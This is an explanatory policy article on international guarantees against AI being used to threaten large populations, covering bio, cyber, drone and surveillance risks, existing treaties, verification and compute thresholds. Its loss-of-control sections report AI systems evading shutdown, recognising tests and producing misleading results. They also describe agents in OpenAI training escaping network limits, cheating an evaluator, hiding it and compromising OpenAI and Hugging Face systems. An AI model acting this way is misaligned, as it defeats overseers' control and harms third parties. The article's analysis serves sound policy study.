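# International guarantees against the use of AI to threaten large populations

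## The dangers to be prevented and what a guarantee means

International guarantees against the use of AI to threaten large populations are arrangements through which states would assure one another, and the public, that nobody will use advanced AI to kill, attack or subjugate people on a mass scale. A guarantee could be a treaty, which legally binds the states that join it, or a political commitment, which is a public promise by governments with no legal force. As of December 2026, no global treaty limits AI and provides for inspections. Governments do discuss the danger at the UN Security Council, where Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, remained divided over whether the technology needs global guardrails, according to Reuters'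 *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

The debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. They are hard to regulate because the same model can tutor a chemistry student, repair a hospital's software and help someone attack that hospital. An outright ban would also block many beneficial uses, and any narrower rule has to specify the harm it is meant to prevent.

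### The harms in question

The first danger is a biological or chemical attack. If five people, one of them with a biology degree, wanted to cause an epidemic, their main obstacle would probably be their own lack of skill, because experiments would fail and nobody in the group would know why. An AI model that gave them expert help after every failure would remove part of that obstacle.

In a cyberattack on essential services, a state in a dispute with its neighbour could set several thousand copies of an AI model to search the software behind the neighbour's power grid, waterworks and hospitals for flaws, and then to exploit them all on one January night. Skilled human hackers can already do this to a few utilities at a time. The copies could do it to hundreds at once, and people would die of cold and missed dialysis.

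Military force without human decision is dangerous partly because it could let a small staff carry out a massacre. Massacres have usually needed many participants, some of whom refuse, hesitate or tell others what is happening. A government fighting an insurgency could instead give a fleet of armed drones a description of the people to attack, such as men of fighting age in one district, with no officer approving the individual strikes.

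A similar shortage of people has limited mass surveillance and persecution. Suppose a government wants to break up a religious minority of two million people. It already collects phone locations, camera footage, payments and messages, but no police force can read all of it. An AI model can, and it can produce a ranked list of names and addresses every morning. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, made a milder version of this point in interviews carried in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), saying that AI in the wrong hands could serve coercive purposes and undermine democratic structures.

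Loss of control differs from these four cases because nobody has to want the harm. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as an AI system acting on its own while people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt it. For example, a company could be testing AI agents, which are programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The agents could escape the test environment and take over computers abroad to get more processing power, including some that run a hospital network.

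There are good reasons to cover this case even though nobody deliberately used AI against the patients. The harm to them is the same whether or not anyone intended it. Their country sees an intrusion coming from a foreign data centre and may have only hours to guess whether it is an accident or an attack. And if an agreement covered only deliberate use, a government caught attacking could easily claim it was an accident.

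### What the UN panel found, and who disagrees

The fullest international assessment of these dangers comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing their risks, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The strength of the evidence varies a lot from one danger to the next.

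The evidence is strongest for cyberattack. Within a few weeks of testing in spring 2026, new AI models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Another had been in a widely used video program for 16 years, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times. On a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, each asking an AI agent to reproduce a known vulnerability, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders gain from the same skill. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Shutting down a power grid also takes more than finding a flaw in a browser, so these results support the January-night scenario but don't establish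 it.

The panel was much less sure about biological and chemical attacks by private groups. Studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered agents, but the panel listed the size of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, among the questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence. The panel also found that AI allows governments and businesses to carry out personalised monitoring of whole populations, and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". These findings concern capacity, as the panel did not count cases of persecution.

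In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could cite laboratory evidence on loss of control. AI systems had violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and leading systems were getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results in them. By September the panel also had evidence from a real incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Bengio said that three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability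 to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

The panel does not address military force, because the resolution that created it limits its work to the non-military domain. The panel interprets this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse, insofar as it concerns the military. It therefore gives governments no assessment of states deliberately using AI weapons against people, which is the case a treaty would address most directly.

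The July report reflects broad consensus, and no panel member has to endorse every point. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, acting may be too late. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released the report, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. That statement is not an estimate of how likely the harm is.

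Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel has the danger wrong and that OpenAI's agents did exactly what their makers had built them to do. In their view, if agents have a fixed goal, no legitimate options and weak norms, harmful shortcuts become the logical way to reach the goal. They object to treating the text that agents produce as evidence of motives, since it only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context. They think the liability of companies is reason enough to act, without a catastrophic-risk narrative that scientists contest. They also cite the panel's own brief, in which some experts find human extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

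The panel agrees with part of this argument, having called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident. The rest concerns loss of control and has little bearing on deliberate misuse, since a drone fleet or a surveillance state can threaten a population without any AI having misaligned goals. Even if Tucker and colleagues are right about what caused the loss of control, a company's software still broke into someone else's systems, and liability helps only where the victim can take the company to court. A foreign government whose ministries were knocked offline would struggle to do that. Their account is a reason to write rules about what developers must do, and to be wary of rules that depend on inferring a model's intentions.

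### How developers build a model, and why it spreads

What an agreement can control depends on how AI systems are built. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets the weights. The developer shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the real continuation, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text and code. In later stages, people or programs score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Many recent models do better when they use more computation for each answer, so the hardware available for inference affects what a model can do.

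The calculation needed to train an AI model, known as compute, requires physical equipment. A high-end AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, but in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep one chip busy for almost 8,000 years, or 29,000 chips for about 100 days. Those chips have to sit close together, with fast connections, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so the run needs a large data centre.

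Very few companies can supply the equipment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three steps in the supply chain where one firm holds at least 80% of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for making leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA in the United States for designing AI chips. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%.

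A finished AI model is a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and running one copy takes about a dozen high-end chips. Anyone who obtains the file, by theft or because the developer published it, can copy it at almost no cost. Developers commonly publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter these "open-weight" models. The panel found that once the weights are out, the developer can do almost nothing to limit misuse, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes and the developer can't recall it. People can smuggle or hide chips, but they can't copy them as they can a file, and each additional chip has to be made in a factory. This is why so many proposals for checking an agreement begin with chips and data centres, and why control is much easier before a model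 exists than after.

### Governments, private groups and developers

The same harm can come from different hands, and a measure that works against one may do nothing against another.

A government that deliberately uses AI to threaten a large population controls the police and courts that would normally stop it. Only other states can hold it to a rule. This requires an agreement between states, a way for each to check that the others are complying (verification), and consequences that the others are willing to impose.

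A private group with access to a model is in a weaker position, and nearly every government would like to stop it. To do so, rival states need mutual inspection less than they need cooperation on domestic laws, security for model weights, limits on who can use the most dangerous capabilities, and controls on the materials an attacker would need. Threats are less effective here, because a group that has no territory, or whose members expect to die, will not worry about sanctions. The aim therefore has to be to keep the means of attack out of its reach.

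No penalty can deter a pure accident, because a developer whose system escapes did not want that outcome, but penalties can deter carelessness. Developers can reduce accidents by testing systems before release, containing them, keeping the ability to shut them down, and reporting problems promptly. However, a company or state that fears punishment for every incident has a reason to conceal the early ones.

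These dangers overlap in practice. A government can arm a private group and deny it, or push a national company to skip its tests. An agreement therefore has to hold each state responsible for what happens on its territory, whatever the intent.

### The four parts of a guarantee

No agreement can make a forbidden act impossible. A guarantee that states could actually give has four parts: a clear rule, a fair chance of detecting a breach, detection early enough to act, and a response that deters.

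Suppose two rivals, North and South, agree that neither will train a model to attack power grids. The rule is precise, the inspectors are good enough to find nearly any breach when they visit, and the penalty is a crippling trade embargo. But the inspectors come only once a year, and a training run takes four months. North starts the week after they leave. When they return, the model has existed for more than seven months, copies of it are in a dozen places, and it has gained access to South's grid. The inspectors report the breach. South must now decide whether to impose an embargo on a country that can cut off its electricity, and it may well not dare. Without early detection, neither the inspectors' skill nor the threat of an embargo protects South, and since North could foresee this, the rule never restrained it.

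The four months in this example are the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to gain the forbidden capability after starting to cheat. Checks have to be less than four months apart, by enough to leave time for a response.

They need not be perfect. Say that South instead gets a monthly check with only a 30% chance of noticing the run. Three checks fall early enough to act on, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If being caught means that North loses the model and also pays a penalty L, while success brings a gain G, then cheating is a bad bet whenever

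p × L > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of timely detection followed by a real response. At 66%, a penalty worth a little over half the gain is enough. At 20%, it has to be four times the gain, and South has to be believed when it threatens something that severe.

Assurance therefore comes in degrees, and strength in one part can make up for some weakness in another. The calculation treats the three checks as independent, which can overstate the chance of detection. If North has found a site where nobody looks, all three will miss it. The calculation also assumes a government that weighs what it could gain against what it could lose, so it does not cover accidents or some terrorists. The highest achievable chance of detection, p, also depends on the activity, because a training run that ties up 29,000 chips for months gives inspectors far more to find than a stolen model running on a dozen.

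## Checking what international law already forbids

Most of these acts were illegal long before language models existed. A general who orders a massacre of civilians commits a war crime even if drones do the killing, and a government that releases plague breaks the law even if it learned how to grow it from a chatbot. States therefore already have a clear rule, one of the four parts of a guarantee, for several of the dangers. Before writing another, they need to know whether each danger is already illegal, whom the law binds, and whether anyone checks compliance.

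Customary law consists of rules that states follow in practice because they accept them as law. It binds every state, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. Some rules also apply to individuals, so a court can imprison a minister or an officer who breaks them.

| Danger | Is it already illegal? | Whom does the law bind? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Yes, including making or keeping the weapon | Nearly all states | No inspectors; states can complain to the UN Security Council |
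| Chemical attack | Yes, including making or keeping the weapon | Nearly all states | Yes, but inspectors look at chemicals and factories, not at AI |
| Cyberattack on power, water or hospitals | Yes in war; in peacetime it depends on the damage | All states | No |
| Massacre by autonomous weapons | The massacre is illegal; the weapon usually isn't | All states, and individuals | Courts, afterwards; each army reviews its own weapons |
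| Mass surveillance and persecution | Persecution is illegal; surveillance often isn't | All states for the worst acts; treaty members for privacy | UN bodies report; courts act only where they have jurisdiction |
| Loss of control | Barely | All states, through a vague duty not to harm others | No |

Chemical weapons are subject to the strongest legal safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 members and a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. It bans states from making or holding any toxic chemical for a purpose it does not permit, so a nerve agent designed by an AI model is as illegal as sarin. But the inspectors have no mandate to examine the model.

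The Genocide Convention of 1948 is the oldest of the relevant treaties on mass killing. It covers killing and four other acts, such as preventing births, when the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. It also obliges its more than 150 member states to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held in 2007 that this duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But the United States and China joined with reservations that keep the court from hearing a genocide case against them unless they consent.

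Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, imprisonment, torture or persecution, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. They do not require intent to destroy a group. The ban on them binds everyone as customary law, but no general treaty is dedicated to these crimes. The UN has scheduled a conference for 2028 and 2029 to write one. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for these crimes, but its roughly 120 member states do not include the United States, China, Russia or India.

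The laws of war apply only in armed conflict. They require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, and a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I, forbids even threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. Article 36 of the protocol requires members to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether it would break the law. Russia and China have joined the protocol. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy but has not joined. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not disclose the results. AI makes these reviews harder because an army can approve a targeting system and then install a retrained model in it, or buy a general model for paperwork and later use it to choose targets. More than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty that addresses these problems.

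In peacetime, a cyberattack falls under the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Shutting down a power grid in winter and letting people freeze would very probably count as a use of force. Planting dormant code in the grid for later use probably would not, though governments disagree about where the line lies. But the dormant code lets the attacker threaten the population, so the law is weakest when the threat begins.

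Of these threats, international law covers loss of control over AI the least. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had killed more than 40 British sailors, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court applied the rule that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to injure another country. The knowledge requirement makes this rule weak here, because a government that never looks inside its AI companies can truthfully say it didn't know.

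### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a total ban without an inspectorate, and its fifty-year record is the best evidence of what such a ban can do. It took effect in March 1975. Members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, never to help anyone else get them, and to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives 189 members, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 after two countries joined in 2025. Israel, Egypt and Syria are among the few countries that are not members.

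The ban covers any germ or toxin, whatever its origin or method of production, if its type or quantity has no peaceful justification. It therefore needs no amendment to cover germs designed with AI. US researchers who used AI to design new viruses in 2026 acted within the law because the viruses attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. Using the same method to make a virus that attacks people, without a medical reason, would be a crime.

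An outsider can't see a purpose, though. The same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon (Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025), and earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries (Lewis, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026). AI adds a second difficulty, because a treaty against weapons can fall short when the "weapon" is a workflow of data, design tools and DNA synthesis (INSS, *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, 2025). A file containing the design of a virus is not a germ. A state that gives the file to terrorists would probably still break the duty not to assist them. But a company that publishes a capable biological design tool for everyone probably doesn't violate the BWC, although its own country may have a law against it.

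A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. Russia asked for an investigation in 2022, alleging that Ukraine and the United States were running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Two Council members voted in favour, three voted against, and ten abstained.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

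The Soviet Union was one of the three governments the treaty named to keep its official documents, but it broke the treaty almost at once. During the 1970s it built a secret network of laboratories and factories, much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The usual published toll is at least 66 dead, though New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts it above 100. The United States asked for an explanation and the Soviet Union blamed tainted meat, but no one had the right to inspect the site. Defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989, revealed the scale of the programme to the outside world, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. According to New Paradigms Forum, Russia has never properly declared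 the programme over, and Vladimir Putin again denies that it existed.

The rule was unambiguous, but it did not restrain the government that most needed restraining. Other states had a strong clue within months of the leak, but they had no way to establish whether that government had broken the rule.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol for verifying compliance. States would have declared their relevant sites and accepted visits and investigations by a new organisation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies, and the talks stopped. Some specialists share the doubt about catching cheats, and Fluegel reports that they increasingly question whether true verification is possible. Visits would still have had a fair chance of finding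 a programme the size of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, but very little chance of finding a small group in a rented laboratory.

### The American proposal and the working group

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". But according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House issued no paper to explain it.

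The United States was due to give details at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno did not discuss verification until the last paragraph of the speech, and did not connect it with AI. Several of these ideas are useful. An AI system that reads scientific papers and customs records could well give an early hint of a hidden programme. But none of them gives anyone the right to enter a building, which outsiders lacked in 1979. Fluegel found no specialist who expects AI tools to close the gap alone.

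Members are discussing these issues in a working group they created in 2022 to strengthen the convention, including its provisions on compliance. The group works by consensus, so a single delegation can block a decision. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, and the annual meeting that should have received the report lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda. According to CBW Events' daily reports from the August 2026 session, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates refused in plenary to confirm wording they had accepted in private, and the Brazilian chairman sent them home early to "think about if they want to be serious". Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States, a year after offering to lead on enforcement, questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

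By the end of that week delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This is less encouraging than it looks, because the agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the unresolved text includes some of the oldest disputes, such as whether a country may refuse to export biological equipment to another. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". On verification, the draft would set up another group to discuss possible measures, but it would not create inspectors.

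The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Whatever the group agrees goes to a review conference in 2027, and the next is due in 2032.

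### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding treaty about AI exists on paper. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties to the treaty must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, keep records that let people challenge decisions, provide remedies, and consider whether some uses warrant a ban. Parties must also address the risks from other private companies' use of AI, but they can choose how. Norway declared that it will apply the convention's main duties to these companies directly, and the EU declared that it will do so through its AI Act.

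The treaty's exceptions exclude most of the AI uses relevant to mass harm. It does not cover national defence, which leaves out military drones. Members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, so a government can exclude a surveillance programme by calling it a security matter, although the programme must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet in use is largely exempt unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights, so the treaty may not cover a dangerous model still in the laboratory. Members set up their own national oversight and report to one another on what they have done, without international inspectors.

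The convention is also not in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed signatures by the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China, Russia or India. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so it still needs four more, including three from members.

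### A government selects a minority for detention

Suppose again that a government wants to break up a religious minority of two million people, and that it licenses a general language model from a foreign company. In January the police connect the model to their existing surveillance data. In February they use it to list 40,000 people, ranked by how devout and well connected each person seems to be. In March the police begin arresting people from the top of the list, and by summer they hold 15,000 without charge.

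The arrests are the easiest part to assess. Holding people without legal grounds because of their religion is arbitrary detention. On this scale, and as government policy, it is very likely also the crimes against humanity of imprisonment and persecution. The officials who ordered it are personally liable. It is probably not genocide, because detention alone is not one of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention and the government may want to scatter the group rather than destroy it. That assessment would change if people started dying in the camps from conditions that officials designed to kill them, or if guards sterilised the women. The laws of war don't apply because there is no war, and no one has to carry out a weapons review because the software isn't a weapon.

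The law is harder to apply to the list compiled in February. Compiling a list injures nobody by itself, so a prosecutor would have to show what the list was for. The surveillance that feeds the model in January may violate the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty, but only if the country has joined (China has signed it but never ratified it), and governments routinely justify surveillance on security grounds. The law therefore gets firmer as the harm gets closer, and becomes really firm only once people have been detained. A guarantee needs the law to be firm earlier, because the time to intervene is in February, before the detentions.

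The company that licensed the model is even harder to hold liable. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies. Under its statute, someone who aids a crime must act for the purpose of facilitating it, and an executive who sells the same model to banks and schools can argue that the purpose was revenue. Older law was stricter, and knowledge could be enough. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, because he knew what the SS was using it for. But Tesch sold poison to a camp, whereas a language model has thousands of ordinary uses and its seller may not know about this one. If the police downloaded an open-weight model instead, there was no sale or contract, so the company had no customer to ask about.

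Something close to this has happened in Xinjiang, in western China. Police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 describe a data platform that flagged 24,412 people there as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The police sent 15,683 of them to what the government calls education and training. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions in the region may amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies. Five weeks later the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the findings.

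### Whether existing law is enough

Lewis thinks that calls for a new agreement on AI and biological weapons are unrealistic. An agreement needs a shared sense of danger, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow, but China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. China might join talks mainly to slow the Americans down. Lewis thinks it is more sensible to ask what should be added to existing treaties.

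A legal argument on the same side is that the present bans are broad because they don't mention technology, while a treaty that listed forbidden AI uses would encourage governments to argue that anything not on the list is allowed. The list would also soon be out of date. A state willing to break the BWC would presumably break a new treaty too.

Lewis also argues that AI changes less than people fear, because biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use and may infect the attacker. This partly explains why they did not become widespread over the past fifty years, though Lewis overstates the point in writing that nobody has used such a weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit for preventing the weapons' spread.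 If the ban restrained states, it may continue to do so. But if states held back because the weapons were unpredictable, an AI system that made them more predictable would remove that restraint, and the BWC has no inspectors to notice.

Koh and Walton (2026), by contrast, want urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. The table partly supports them. Lewis is largely right that the law already prohibits deliberate attacks, and another declaration that massacres are illegal would add nothing. But existing law places no duty on those who build and sell the most capable models, has no real rule for loss of control, and, except for chemicals, gives no one the right to check before the harm is done. The Sverdlovsk outbreak is a strong reason to think that the missing checks matter more than the missing rules.

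But supplementing the old treaties is not obviously easier than writing a new one. An amendment to the BWC takes effect only once a majority of members have accepted it, and it binds only those that accept it. Any plan for inspections would also need the agreement of the same governments that have spent four years on the working group's report. And the BWC could cover only biology, so power grids, drones and surveillance would each need a separate negotiation, even though the same model might serve for all of them.

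## Deciding which AI uses and systems to prohibit

Governments that wanted to regulate the people who build and sell the most capable models would have to decide what to prohibit. They could prohibit certain uses of AI, any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, any training run above a certain amount of computation, or all further development beyond some point.

Dual use complicates all these choices, because the same model can serve medicine and weapons. In gene therapy, doctors carry a healthy gene into a patient's cells inside the shell of a harmless virus. Many patients already have antibodies that destroy the shell, so laboratories use AI models to design shells that the antibodies don't recognise. A weapons programme developing a virus to infect vaccinated people would look for much the same capability.

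| Line drawn by | What it catches | What it misses | What an inspector would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Attacks and persecution, with any model | Preparation that looks like ordinary work | Orders, records of what the model did, and evidence of purpose |
| Tested capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | The model itself, with its safeguards off |
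| Training compute | Large training runs, before the model exists | Small or specialised models, and stolen copies | Chips, and records of what they ran |
| Halt to development | Future general models, including ones nobody knows how to test | Harm from models that already exist | Nearly all large groups of chips, and the work of researchers |

### Prohibiting uses

A ban on uses restricts ordinary users the least. It lets a gene-therapy laboratory keep its model while making a weapons programme illegal, and the Biological Weapons Convention already works this way. The ban also does not need updating when models improve.

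But an inspector has to establish what a model is being used for. For weeks, a gene-therapy laboratory and a weapons laboratory could send a model almost identical requests, and few governments would let foreigners read the requests of their army or police. Inspectors would also have very little warning, because a government that already runs a capable model on its tax records can start using it against a religious minority in an afternoon. Its breakout time, the time it needs to move from permitted to prohibited use, is close to zero.

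Bans on particular uses of AI are easiest to apply when the use has no legitimate purpose, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons without human approval. Bans on surveillance are much harder to apply because nearly every state does some surveillance and describes it as police work.

### Prohibiting capabilities

A capability rule applies to the model, whatever its owner intends. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes one way to test for a dangerous capability. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. Some developers already specify such capabilities in advance and use the test results in their decisions about release.

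A treaty would need a threshold for how much a model may raise novices' success rate, and that threshold would be hard to agree on. Suppose that 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of another 50 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but with groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 24. The government whose company made the model would argue that the model lowered the rate.

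Negotiators would also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that could help an attacker may still pass. It would fail with the refusals removed, and a strict rule would then bar the gene-therapy laboratory from using it too. Testing without refusals is more realistic for any model whose weights a thief might steal, because the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing. A treaty could still let the developer keep a model that fails, provided that the developer guards the weights and gives access only to laboratories it has vetted.

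Testers also cannot examine a model until its developer has trained it, and by then someone may have copied it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks, warns that capability evaluations are not on track for the role many people expect them to play. The UN panel found that leading models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that behaves differently under test can have abilities that the testers never see.

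Under a bill that Anthropic has pitched to US lawmakers, the government could block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). These thresholds are clearer than the word "dangerous", but someone still has to forecast the harm. Although a court can settle disputes about the forecast within one country, two rival states may not have a court that both accept.

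### Counting training operations

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies. It appeals to negotiators because inspectors can count chips before the model exists. The computation in a training run is

C = N × P × U × T

where N is the number of chips, P is the number of operations per second that each chip can perform at its peak, U is the share of that peak it achieves in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40% of the peak, and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

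10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

This run would stay below a threshold of 10^26 but exceed the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The Act doesn't ban such a model, but it requires the developer to do more, such as test the model and report serious incidents.

An inspector can count the chips, look up their peak speed and note the dates, but may have to take the operator's word for the 40% utilisation. Even at 100% of peak, which no real run achieves, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, so these chips could not have reached 10^26 in 90 days. The inspector still has to know that no other data centre contributed. When a data centre's chips could have crossed the threshold, the inspector also needs evidence of what they were doing, which is much harder to get.

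A model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that size is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. It is a poor guide in biology. ESM3, a protein-design model that a US company announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of a 10^26 threshold. A gene-therapy laboratory would probably use a model of that kind. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That lower threshold covers the specialised models, but also a good deal of ordinary medical research.

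A compute threshold also does nothing about a stolen model, because the thief doesn't have to train it. And a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which transfers some of the large model's ability with far fewer operations.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability, and used it to estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Over those two years, the hardware needed for a 100-day training run would fall from 29,000 chips to about 800. If a treaty kept its threshold at 10^26,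 anyone with 800 chips could then legally build what the negotiators had meant to prevent.

The rate is uncertain. An earlier study led by Ho estimated it at threefold a year, which would still reduce the hardware needed to about 3,200 chips in two years. A single scale also averages over many skills, and the compute needed to design viruses may have fallen faster or more slowly than the average.

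A threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high to cover some frontier models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it supported a California law, but since June it has proposed 10^25.

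A lower threshold covers more developers who pose little danger. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could burden small companies and give the richest ones an edge, and said that leading models use roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). His figure is compatible with Anthropic's. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), noted that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the largest may well have used more than 10^26. A threshold high enough to spare small companies would cover those few largest models but miss some very capable ones that used slightly less compute.

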